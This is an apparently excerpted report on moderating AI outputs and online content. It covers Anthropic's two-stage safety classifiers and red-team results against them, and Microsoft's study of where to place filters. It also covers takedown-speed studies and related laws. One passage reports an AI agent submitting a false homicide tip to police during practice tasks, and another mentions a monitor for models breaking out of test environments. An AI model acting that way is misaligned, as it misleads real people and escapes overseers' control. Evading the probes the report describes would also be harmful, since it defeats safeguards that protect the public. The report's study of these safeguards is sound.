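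Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a streaming filter can run after each token or small batch. Text keeps appearing on the user's screen until the filter's score crosses the threshold.

### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic's 2025 weapons filters, the Constitutional Classifiers, paired an input filter with a streaming filter. The two worked separately, so the streaming filter scored answers without the questions. This was a weakness because some answers look harmless unless you know what the user asked. In January 2026, Anthropic published a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which uses an "exchange classifier". It scores the prompt first, then scores the answer in batches, together with the conversation that led to it.

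Testers who tried to get past both designs found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the exchange classifier. But it used 50% more computing power than the older pair, so Anthropic put a much cheaper check in front of it. The resulting system works in three steps:

1. A probe scores every exchange while Claude, Anthropic's model, is writing. The probe is a simple formula that multiplies the numbers inside Claude's network by learned weights and adds them up. Claude has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.
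2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic made by retraining a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier checks both the prompt and the answer so far. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses if the total is too high.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, shows why two stages need little compute. The total is the compute for the first stage plus the compute for the second multiplied by the share of traffic that reaches it. The study gives rough figures of 0.1% of the main model's compute for a probe and 25% for a large classifier. If 5.5% of traffic reaches the classifier, the total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%.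 Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's extra compute at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only triggers a second check. On real traffic, the second check allowed roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text is awkward because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences that the probe shouldn't learn to flag. Anthropic's training method therefore gives little weight to passages that the probe scores as harmless and a lot of weight to passages that it confidently scores as harmful. The method heavily penalizes confident mistakes on harmless exchanges, because in live use one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. It also averages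 the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger the probe.

Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the 2025 version. The announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the figure in the paper covers all refused queries, so some of these refusals may have been correct. Most of the drop seems to have come from better training and tuning rather than from the two-stage design, because the older pair of filters refused only 0.073% when Anthropic rebuilt it for comparison.

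Testers then made about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours, to get answers to eight questions about weapons. They found one serious weakness, which Anthropic defines as a method that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. At the rate testers had found weaknesses in the older pair, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four. The new system is therefore probably stronger, though a single find is a small basis for comparison. Experts outside the paid testing programme did find methods that worked generally against an intermediate version, which had two stages but no probe, but doing so took a lot of effort and automated tools.

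An exchange that the probe clears never reaches the stronger classifier, so an attacker only has to fool the probe. Cunningham and colleagues warned about this in the earlier study, which did not test direct attacks on the probes. The later testing makes this less of a concern.

### Microsoft's comparison of placements

Anthropic's filter covers a few topics and has to withstand people who work hard to defeat it. Most moderation deals with broader subjects, such as hate speech and self-harm, and with users who aren't trying to get past a filter. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares the places where a provider can put a filter in this more ordinary setting. The researchers work at Microsoft and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

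Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts in English about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and deliberately made about half of them harmful. The researchers sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with outside filters switched off. People then rated each prompt and answer for severity, and the researchers counted medium and high ratings as harmful. The researchers then applied Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety filter to the prompts, the answers, or both, and worked out what each user would have received.

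They measured usefulness, the share of all prompts for which the user gets a harmless and relevant answer, and harmful exposure, the share for which the user gets a harmful answer. A blocked prompt or answer counts towards neither.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset of conversations between users and chatbots. This time GPT-5 wrote the answers, a different filter checked them, and language models did the grading.

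| What the filter checks | Usefulness, Microsoft prompts | Harmful exposure, Microsoft prompts | Usefulness, ToxicChat | Harmful exposure, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.68% | 95.8% | 1.33% |
| Prompt only | 47.8% | 1.28% | 84.3% | 0.28% |
| Response only | 85.7% | 2.40% | 92.6% | 0.62% |
| Prompt and response | 45.8% | 0.96% | 83.2% | 0.19% |

On both sets, checking only the response preserved the most useful answers, and checking both the prompt and the response let through the least harm.

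The best placement therefore depends on how much harmful exposure a deployer will accept. Suppose a company tests its chatbot on the Microsoft prompts and sets a limit of 2.5%. All three placements meet the limit, and checking only the response gives the most useful answers. If the company lowers the limit to 2%, it has to check prompts instead, and usefulness drops from 85.7% to 47.8%. At a limit of 1%, it has to check both prompts and responses. Below 0.96%, none of the three meets the limit, and the company needs a better filter or a safer model. On ToxicChat, the same changes happen at limits of 0.62%, 0.28% and 0.19%.

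Without a filter, the models gave 46 harmful answers to the Microsoft prompts. The response filter stopped 16 of these, but users also lost 104 useful answers, or between six and seven for each harmful one stopped. Adding the input filter stopped 18 more harmful answers, but users lost another 498 useful ones, or about 28 for each harmful one stopped.

### Why checking the response did well

The models responded safely to 581 of the 618 harmful prompts, either by declining or by handling the subject carefully. An input filter still blocks many of those 581 prompts, while a response filter has to catch only the harmful answers.

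Harmless prompts can also lead to harmful answers, as they did in nine of the 46 cases. One prompt stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe. GPT-4 replied with a description of how the device crushed and broke fingers, which annotators rated as medium-severity violence. An input filter is unlikely to predict such a response from the prompt.

A larger comparison, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), found an even weaker link between malicious prompts and harmful responses. It gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs. The original datasets labelled 53% of the prompts as malicious, but only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. Of those 509 prompts, 159 drew a harmful response from just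 one model and only 18 from all seven. An input filter that ignores which model will answer therefore has to block many prompts to be safe.

Overall, the prompt and response labels matched in 50.46% of pairs, barely better than chance. This somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, because in two of the four datasets "malicious" marks a prompt injection (an attempt to override a model's instructions), which need not request harmful content.

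The gap in usefulness that Hu and colleagues measured also depends heavily on how they defined usefulness. They counted a model's refusal of a hateful request as useful if it explained why, but didn't count an input filter's standard notice blocking the same request. Of the 622 Microsoft prompts that the input filter blocked, only 41 were harmless, and the response filter blocked the answers to 26 harmless prompts. People making harmless requests would therefore have noticed much less difference between the two placements than the gap between 47.8% and 85.7% suggests.

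The definition is still defensible because a good refusal can matter. Someone who writes about wanting to hurt themselves needs more than a notice that the system has blocked their message. But a company that cares only about its well-behaved users could reasonably ignore most of the gap.

The test set also contains far more harmful prompts than a chatbot normally receives. To see whether this affected the results, the researchers ran the filters on 150,454 real prompts from two days of use, with software instead of people labelling the harm. When they checked only responses, rather than prompts as well, blocks fell by about 52 and harmful answers shown rose by about two. Both changes are in the same direction as in the main experiment, but they are tiny. This data had no relevance labels, so the researchers couldn't measure usefulness.

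Each conversation in the main experiment had one prompt and one answer, so the results don't cover users who spread a harmful request over several messages. The experiment also used the same filter for prompts and answers, although the filter works best on short, prompt-like text. The Microsoft prompts averaged 19 words and the answers 205, so a filter built for long answers might have done better.

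The response filter missed 30 of the 46 harmful answers, which left plenty of room for improvement. Missing about two-thirds may be tolerable for mildly offensive text, but it would be unacceptable for weapons instructions.

Anthropic's filter improved when it used the prompt, which seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' results. But they tested a filter that scored the prompt and the answer separately and blocked if either score was too high, not one that uses the prompt to interpret the answer, as Anthropic's does. Their experiment is a good argument against blocking people for their prompts alone, but it gives no reason to ignore the prompt when judging the answer.

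### Rewriting instead of blocking

Hu and colleagues also tried replacing the answers that the response filter blocked. When the filter flags an answer, a small classifier uses the prompt to choose between attempting a safe version and refusing with an explanation. A small language model then writes the replacement, and the original filter checks it. The user gets the replacement if it passes. Otherwise, the user gets a standard block, and the system doesn't try again.

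With rewriting, usefulness on the Microsoft prompts rose from 85.7% to 95.0%, slightly above the 94.0% with no filter. Rewriting produced replacements that passed the filter for 117 of 120 flagged answers, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. On ToxicChat, usefulness rose from 92.6% to 96.0%.

The system rewrites only what the filter flags, so users would still have seen the harmful answers that the filter missed, 30 on the Microsoft prompts and 35 on ToxicChat.

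The system also refused in 83 of the 120 rescued cases, so much of the gain came from replacing a standard notice with a refusal that addressed the request. This is a modest improvement for a user who wanted an answer.

Some replacement responses were worse than the originals. When a prompt claimed that Hindus were less intelligent than other people, the model replied with a detailed rebuttal, but the filter flagged it and the system replaced it with a short refusal that suggested looking at evidence on education and income.

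More seriously, reviewers found that some answers on subjects close to self-harm had lost the helpline or other crisis information in the original. Hu and colleagues couldn't say how often this happened. Their usefulness score wouldn't have revealed these omissions, because an answer can be harmless and relevant and still leave out the information the reader most needs. They recommend special rules for sensitive subjects, along with human oversight.

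Rewriting also takes time. Choosing between a rewrite and a refusal, then writing it, took about half a second on average when the small classifier made the choice and almost 14 seconds when large language models did. Neither figure includes the time for the original answer or the two filter checks.

### Stopping an answer partway

People expect a chatbot to start replying at once, which is a problem for any filter that needs a finished answer. The provider can hold back the whole answer until the check is complete, but the user then sees nothing while the model writes. GPT-5's answers to the ToxicChat prompts averaged 438 words. At 20 words a second, a model would take about 22 seconds to write an answer of that length.

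Alternatively, the provider can show the text immediately and retract it if the filter flags it. By then the user may have read or copied it. Retraction might still help with a defamatory story that the user hasn't yet posted, but it is nearly useless against harm that occurs as soon as the user receives the text.

As a compromise, a streaming filter can hold back only the opening of an answer. If it withholds the first 40 words until the first check, the same model's answer would start about two seconds late. Whether this works depends on how much of an answer the filter needs to classify it.

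Mishra and colleagues tested this by training five classifiers on complete responses and then giving them only the beginning of each response. Classifiers scored higher if they caught more harmful responses and flagged fewer harmless ones. A perfect score was 1, and random guessing would score about 0.04 on this dataset. With the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their score on full responses. Four of the five had made most of that gain with only the first 10%.

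The best classifier, a retrained version of Llama Guard 3, scored about 0.05 with the prompt alone, 0.78 with 30% of the response and 0.885 with the full response. With full responses, it caught 88% of the harmful ones, and three-quarters of those it flagged were harmful.

Early detection probably works because a model's first words tend to show whether it will comply. An answer that begins with an apology is usually a refusal, and one that begins with "Sure!" and a numbered step usually complies. Early detection can miss an answer that starts harmlessly and turns harmful later, so the filter has to keep checking to the end.

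Mishra and colleagues didn't run a live system that stopped answers, so they can't say how much harmful text a user would see before the answer was stopped. A live filter also can't detect when an answer is 30% complete, because the answer's final length isn't known until it ends. Training on unfinished text could help. Mishra and colleagues describe a monitor by Li and others, trained on word-by-word labels, that scored 0.95 out of 1 after an average of 18% of the response, though on a different dataset and measure.

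Anthropic accepts that its offline tests of the probe may understate how often attacks succeed, because it counted an attack as defeated if the filter raised an alarm at any point in the answer. If the alarm came near the end, a user watching the text appear could already have read most of it. For the most dangerous subjects, Mishra and colleagues suggest also keeping an input filter, which would block the request before any text appears.

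### Checking an action before it happens

Timing the check is harder for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent writes commands, such as an instruction to send an email or submit a web form, and other software carries them out. This may happen dozens of times before the agent writes its final answer. A response filter that checks only the final answer comes too late, as Hu and colleagues point out, so the monitor has to check each command before the software runs it.

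Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 came to a police page about an unsolved murder while inventing and performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in and submitted the tip form, falsely writing that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

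A filter that checked only for harmful language would probably have passed the tip, which was polite and sounded helpful. The harm came from sending an invented statement to real detectives. To prevent it, a monitor would have needed evidence that the form was real and the task was only practice, and to act before Claude submitted the form.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that acts at that point, though against a different danger. It watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before Anthropic introduced it in August, automated reviews of most evaluations covered only a sample of the records, after the fact. The false tip went undetected and unreported for about two months, a delay the Philadelphia police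 called "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitors reliably catch such actions.

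## How quickly content spreads and how quickly platforms remove it

In the earlier example, the platform removed the mayor's picture after 3,000 of its 5,000 expected views, preventing 40% of them. How many views a real platform prevents depends on how quickly it acts and how quickly people see the content. Removing a fake the next day achieves little if most people see it in the first few hours, but if it circulates for weeks, the platform has time to receive a complaint and review the content carefully.

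Researchers have used Facebook posts, EU records combined with a simulation, and a mathematical model of Twitter to estimate how much of a post's spread can be prevented by removing it. For removal after about a day, the estimates range from 13% to about 60%. They cover social media posts in general, and AI fakes may spread at a different pace.

### What removals prevent on Facebook

In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) tracked public Facebook posts from news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They followed more than 2.6 million posts from 17,504 pages for about six weeks in the summer of 2023, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research*. They checked the English pages every six hours and the Ukrainian and Russian pages every two, recording each post's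 engagement (likes, comments and shares) and whether it was still online.

The typical post received half its engagement within three hours, and 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours. The top 1% of posts drew 58% of all engagement in English, 57% in Russian and 45% in Ukrainian.

Only 0.7% of posts in English, 0.5% in Russian and 0.2% in Ukrainian were removed. Removing them prevented only 24–30% of their predicted engagement. Laura Edelson's explanation is that "Facebook has a fast feed algorithm and slow content moderation."

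Edelson and colleagues call their measure prevented dissemination, the share of a post's predicted engagement that its removal prevented. Nobody can observe what a removed post would have gone on to receive, so the researchers trained a model to predict it. An earlier study by some of the same people, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, used simple averages, which make the calculation easier to follow:

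1. Take the posts from the same Facebook page that stayed online, and average their engagement at each age.
2. Find how old the removed post was when the researchers last saw it online.
3. Add up the engagement that the average surviving post gained after that age. This is the prevented engagement.
4. Divide it by the sum of the prevented engagement and the engagement that the removed post had already received.

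Suppose a post has 790 likes, comments and shares when Facebook removes it 21 hours after it was posted, and other posts from that page typically gain another 210 after that age. The removal prevented 210 of an expected 1,000 interactions, or 21%.

Goldstein and colleagues used separate averages for viral posts (at least 14,600 engagements) because people respond to them for longer. To test the method, they pretended to remove 10,000 posts that had stayed up. Their predictions of total engagement were off by 3.2% for ordinary posts and 4.5% for viral ones.

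Researchers studied Facebook posts from 2,551 US news publishers around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and found that 10,811 had been removed. In the three weeks before the crisis, the typical removed post was 21 hours old when the researchers last saw it. Removals prevented 21.2% of predicted engagement in those weeks and 25.8% in the days around the attack. On 12 January, after announcing stricter rules, Facebook began removing many older posts. Posts removed more than 30 hours after publication had already received almost all the engagement they were ever likely to get, so removing them prevented only 0.6% of predicted engagement.

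Only 61 of the 3,843 posts removed before the crisis were viral, but they accounted for 45% of the engagement. Removing a viral post prevented an average of 7,289 engagements, compared with 151 for an ordinary post. Yet Facebook took slightly longer to remove the viral posts. Goldstein and colleagues suggest having people review posts that seem likely to go viral, or recommending all new posts more slowly to give reviewers more time.

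The two studies agree fairly well, given that they cover different years and languages. Some of the gap between 21% and 24–30% may come from how often the researchers checked. Goldstein and colleagues had data from only one check a day, so they missed many posts that Facebook removed within hours, and these fast removals prevent the most engagement. An error in the other direction partly offsets this. A post could stay up for as long as a day after it was last seen, and the method counts any engagement it collected in that time as prevented.

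Neither study could include posts that Facebook blocked before publication. Facebook claims to delete up to 90% of violating content before users are likely to have seen it. If so, its whole system performs much better than these percentages, which describe only posts that got past the first checks. The researchers also didn't know why any particular post had disappeared, though Edelson says most of the posts removed in the later study were spam. News pages already have an audience, whereas a fake from an unknown account may take longer to reach viewers, which would give the platform more time to remove it.

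### How long illegal posts stay online

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares five platforms using a public EU database in which platforms record their moderation decisions. Each record gives the date the content was posted and the date the platform acted. The researchers used the 2024 records, about 513,000, in which platforms described the content as illegal. They left out X because its data looked suspicious.

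For each platform, they fitted a curve in which the share of these posts still online after t days is e^(−t/τ). Here τ (tau) is the expected takedown delay, which is the average delay if the curve fits. The last column of the table gives the share that would still be online after a week, calculated from the curve.

| Platform | Removals examined | Expected delay | Still online after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
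| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 31% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 80% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 92% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 95% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 98% |

The true averages are probably longer, because the curve gives too little weight to posts that stay up for many months. The records also leave out illegal posts that the platforms never removed.

But these delays come from decisions based on illegality, which make up fewer than 1% of platforms' moderation decisions. Platforms attribute the rest to breaches of their own terms. Illegality cases may need legal review, which could help explain why Facebook's expected delay is a month here, while the typical removed post in Goldstein and colleagues' study lasted less than a day. On YouTube, 92% of the records concern copyright, so its 286-day delay is very weak evidence of how it handles deepfakes.

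TikTok's records by type of content are more useful. Its expected delay was six days for non-consensual intimate images, five for both child sexual abuse material and defamation, and 54 for fraud. YouTube's expected delay for defamation was 36 days. AI-made pictures could appear in any of these categories, but the records don't list them separately from other content.

### Simulating faster removal

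Truong and colleagues then simulated how such delays affect the spread of illegal content. Their model contains 10,006 accounts joined by about 1.8 million follower links taken from Twitter data. At each step, an account can post something new, reshare an item from its feed or do nothing. Accounts are more likely to reshare items that are appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of new posts are illegal, and at each step the platform removes any given illegal post with probability 1 − e^(−1/τ). A removed post disappears from every feed at once, including those it reached through reshares.

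The researchers tried expected removal delays from two hours to 739 days and compared each result with that of a network without removals. They measured the share of illegal content in people's feeds, how many times users saw it, and its reach.

In the model, removal with an expected delay below nine hours cut views, reach and the amount of illegal content in feeds by roughly 95–100%. With a one-day delay, it reduced views and reach by only about 60%. Longer delays also weakened removal's effect on the amount of illegal content in feeds, and beyond 46 days removal made no measurable difference. TikTok and Facebook remove content quickly enough to have some effect in the model, but Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube do not.

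The result for nine hours is probably too optimistic. The model sets user activity and the chance of removal per day, so each step seems to represent about a day, which is too long to track a post through its first few hours. The typical Facebook post in Edelson and colleagues' data got half of its engagement in its first three hours, so removing it at nine hours could not have prevented 95% of its engagement.

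The model also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. If people find them more appealing, delays do more damage than the model predicts. It also leaves out recommendations from accounts that a user doesn't follow, which supply much of what people see on TikTok. These simplifications make the exact thresholds doubtful. But posts from news pages on Facebook get most of their engagement within two days, so removing one after several weeks would achieve little.

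### Why late removal can still help

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, are more hopeful about removal after 24 hours. They treat a harmful post as the start of a chain in which each post prompts others. Removing a post prevents the further posts it would have prompted, and any that those would have prompted in turn.

Their calculation uses these quantities:

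- **n∗**, the potential harm, is the average number of further harmful posts that one post directly prompts if nobody removes it. It is below 1, because chains on social media eventually die out.
- **Δ** (delta), the reaction time, is the takedown delay.
- **n∗(Δ)**, the actual harm, is the number of further posts that one post directly prompts before its removal.
- **The half-life** is the time a post takes to prompt half of its n∗ further posts.
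- **c** is a short waiting time before people react, which the researchers set at 30 seconds.
- **θ** (theta) describes how quickly people lose interest. A higher value means that they forget the post sooner.

Three formulas connect them:

half-life = c × (2^(1/θ) − 1)

n∗(Δ) = n∗ × [1 − (c / (c + Δ))^θ]

harm reduction = (n∗ − n∗(Δ)) / (1 − n∗(Δ))

The last formula calculates harm reduction as the percentage by which removal shortens the chain of posts. Without removal, one post starts a chain that averages 1 / (1 − n∗) posts, including the original, which is the same sum used to get 5,000 viewers for the mayor's picture. Removal reduces the average to 1 / (1 − n∗(Δ)) posts.

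Schneider and Rizoiu estimated these values from tweets posted in the second half of 2022. For tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, which people often use to deny climate change, the middle estimates were an n∗ of 0.75 and a half-life of 7.48 minutes. The first formula then gives a θ of about 0.25.

Suppose the platform removes every such post after 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds. The fraction c / (c + Δ) is 30 / 86,430, and raising it to the power 0.25 gives about 0.136. So about 13.6% of the posts that a tweet directly prompts would come after the first day. n∗(Δ) is therefore 0.75 × 0.864, or about 0.65. The average chain shrinks from 4 posts to about 2.8, a harm reduction of 29%.

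The total reduction is about twice 13.6% because removal reduces every generation of the chain. The effect is larger when each post prompts more posts. With the same half-life but an n∗ of 0.9, removal after 24 hours would shorten the average chain from 10 posts to about 4.5, a reduction of 55%. For #climatescam as a whole, the researchers estimated that 24-hour removal would reduce spread by 15–50%, depending on how strongly people were spreading the content at the time. For #americafirst, a hashtag about US politics with an n∗ of 0.44, they estimated a reduction of 13%.

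These results hold only if the platform finds and removes every post in the chain 24 hours after it appears. If it removed only the original #climatescam post, the average chain would shrink by 10%, from 4 posts to about 3.6. Schneider and Rizoiu also fitted the model to all tweets with these hashtags, harmful or not, and assumed the harmful ones spread the same way.

### Comparing the estimates

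| Study | What removal reduces | What happens to copies and reshares | Effect of removal after about a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | Engagement with the removed post | The study does not follow them | 21% |
| Schneider and Rizoiu | Further harmful posts in the chain | The platform removes each one a day after it appears | 13% and 29% for the two hashtags, up to 50% at times |
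| Truong and colleagues | People who see any illegal post | They vanish together with the original | About 60% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies treat copies. Goldstein and colleagues estimated the effect of real removals on one post at a time. In the other two studies, a hypothetical platform acts on the whole chain of reshares, and the study in which it removes all reshares at once reports the largest effect. A platform that deletes only the post named in a complaint should expect an effect near the lower estimates. One that uses digital fingerprints to find copies could do better, at least until people start altering the picture.

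All three studies count every view or post equally. That is a reasonable approximation for a fabricated news picture, but it overstates the value of late removal for a fake nude, because the image can humiliate the victim as soon as a few people she knows have seen it.

### Why deadlines leave most of the delay untouched

Lawmakers have tried to speed up removal by setting deadlines, but the countdown normally starts when someone notifies the platform. A picture may already have been online for weeks by then.

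Truong and colleagues found that most platforms report acting quickly once they receive a notice. In the platforms' 2024 EU reports, the median time was under 24 hours, and in 2022 reports for Germany and Austria, they said they had removed 80% of illegal content within a day. Since the full delays in the EU database run from days to months, much of the time probably passes before anyone flags the content. The database doesn't record when platforms received a notice, so the researchers couldn't measure the time before and after it separately.

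Schneider and Rizoiu's formula measures reaction time from publication, so it includes any delay before a post is reported. For a post that spreads like #climatescam, removal within 48 hours of publication would reduce harm by 26%, and removal within two hours by 43%. But if nobody reports the post for five days, a 48-hour deadline starting at the report would give a total reaction time of seven days and reduce harm by 20%. Cutting that deadline to two hours would raise the reduction only to 21%.

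Victims often have to find the images themselves. Qiwei Li, a University of Michigan researcher who has interviewed survivors of image abuse, describes people searching for their own pictures, documenting and reporting them, and starting again when they reappear on another site (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). Some victims have no way to search, because many deepfake nudes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages (Indicator, *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*).

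### The deadlines now in force

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on notices "in a timely manner" and remove illegal content "expeditiously", but it sets no fixed number of hours. Older national laws in Germany and Austria gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. Schneider and Rizoiu treated 24 hours as the EU limit, but that figure matches these national laws. France passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down, partly because the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge's decision.

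In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image shared without the consent of the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this requirement on 19 May 2026. According to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the Act covers AI-made images as well as real ones, and platforms must also remove any identical copies they know of. The penalty is $53,088 per violation. People who post the images can face criminal penalties, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

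India's deadlines are much shorter. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours to remove unlawful content and two hours to remove non-consensual intimate images (Aryan, 2026, *Govt toughens rules on AI content, mandates 3-hour takedown timeline*). The previous limit for unlawful content was 36 hours (*India Tightens Deepfake Rules*, 2026). The three hours run from a request by the authorities (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*), so they too exclude the time before anyone notices the content. However, the new rules also expand platforms' duties to detect material proactively (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*), which could shorten that time.

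The Indian rules are already in dispute. Sinha (2026) writes in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* that the country's automated takedown mandate has led to a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms. On 25 November, an official of the youth wing of the opposition Congress party asked the Delhi High Court to strike down a central part of the mandate. The official claims in the petition that Meta's systems have become "an instrument for the suppression of lawful political expression". If the court agrees, some of the restrictions will have been mistakes, so the surge can't serve as evidence that the deadlines are working.

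In the United States, early checks have looked mainly at whether victims can file a removal request and haven't measured how long platforms then take to remove the image. Indicator reviewed 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to report deepfake nudes on all except Apple's App Store. Some routes were hard to find, and Bluesky appeared to require an account. Meta told Indicator that it uses digital fingerprints to remove identical copies of known images and block new uploads of them.

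A test of X from before the law took effect gives some reason to expect the law to help. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li and colleagues posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented people on X, then reported them while posing as the people shown. Within 25 hours, X had removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations, which US law requires platforms to deal with. After three weeks, it had removed none of the 25 reported under its own policy against non-consensual nudity.

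The test involved one platform and a small number of images, but a result of 25 to none is unlikely to be chance. Li concludes that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The TAKE IT DOWN Act now adds legal pressure to reports of intimate images too, provided that platforms expect the FTC to enforce it. In September, the FTC asked people to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Victims' advocates told Axios that platforms still reveal too little about how they decide which posts to remove, and that it may take a court case to find out (*What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*, 2026).

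## Whether wide reach can be predicted in time

Reviewers could prevent far more engagement if they checked viral posts first, but a post that is about to go viral may look much like any other at upload. In Edelson and colleagues' data, the top 1% of English posts drew more than half of all engagement. A platform that could identify those posts immediately could cover that share of engagement by reviewing only one post in a hundred.

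Researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict wide reach in time, and much of the disagreement depends on whether the forecaster may watch the first few reshares before predicting. Nearly all the evidence concerns social media posts in general, and some of it predates modern image generators, so it applies to AI outputs only if they spread similarly.

### Will five reshares become ten?

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied public photos uploaded to Facebook in June 2013. They counted each photo's reshares for 28 days and kept those with at least five, which left 150,572 photos and about 9.2 million reshares. They used a statistical model to predict, from information about each photo's first five reshares, whether the total would reach ten.

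Ten is a fair target because about half of all cascades double, so guessing would be right only about half the time. If the target were a huge cascade, a model could predict "no" every time and almost always be right, because huge cascades are so rare.

Doubling is the median outcome because cascade sizes roughly follow a power law, in which large sizes become rarer at a steady rate. Of the cascades that reach at least k reshares, the share that go on to reach at least x is

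(k / x)^(α − 1)

where α, the exponent, describes how quickly large cascades become rare. If α is 2, the share is simply k / x, which equals one half when x is 2k. Cheng and colleagues measured an exponent of about 2.1, which would put the median at 1.88k, and they confirmed that the median in their data was close to double.

By the same formula, with an exponent of 2, only one in 1,000 photos with five reshares would reach 5,000, which takes about ten doublings. A model that correctly predicts the next doubling four times out of five may still be poor at predicting which photos will go viral.

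The model's accuracy depended heavily on what information it had:

| Information the model used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of the first reshares and views | 78.0% |
| The people who reshared | 73.0% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| Shape of the cascade and links between resharers | 67.1% |
| The original poster | 63.7% |
| Content of the photo and caption | 55.8% |

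Photos whose first reshares came quickly tended to keep growing. Predictions were right more than 80% of the time for photos from pages, which belong to companies, celebrities and other public entities, but slightly under 70% of the time for photos from individual users. A fake from an ordinary person's account would therefore be in the group whose spread is harder to predict.

Accuracy also improved as the model was given data on more reshares. It was easier to predict whether 25 reshares would become 50 than whether five would become ten. In another test, Cheng and colleagues took photos that had all reached at least 100 reshares and predicted which would grow beyond the group's median. Accuracy rose steadily with each extra reshare included in the data, up to the hundredth.

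### What content reveals before anyone posts it

A provider's filter has to act before anyone has reshared the output. It has the content, which was the weakest source of information in Cheng and colleagues' study, but it usually has no data on which account will post the output or how many followers that account has.

The researchers' software for analyzing content was crude by current standards. It estimated whether a photo showed food, a landmark or overlaid text, and counted emotional words in the caption. A modern model might detect what makes a picture appealing.

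Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025), in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, tried to predict early which of 46,578 memes from 25 Reddit communities would go viral. They used Google's Gemini to describe each meme's images, text, tone and likely audience, and trained several neural networks directly on the images and text. About 5% of the memes counted as viral, by a measure that combined engagement, adjusted for community size, with how fast engagement grew.

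Each model's score measures how well it ranked viral memes above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.05. No model that used only content scored above 0.13. Two hours after posting, a model using only information about the author, the community and the meme's progress through Reddit's rankings scored 0.35, one using only early engagement scored 0.54, and the full model, which used everything, scored 0.65. It scored 0.43 after half an hour and 0.80 after seven hours. The definition of "viral" included growth speed, which gave the timing data a small built-in advantage, but that can't explain why the content-only models scored so low.

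Better image recognition therefore seems unlikely to let a provider forecast reach. Reach often depends on the account that posts the content, as it did with the AI-written posts that OpenAI traced. A provider should instead decide what to block by how much harm the output would do if it spread. A platform is better able to forecast reach, even at upload, because it knows the poster's history and followers.

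### The cost of waiting

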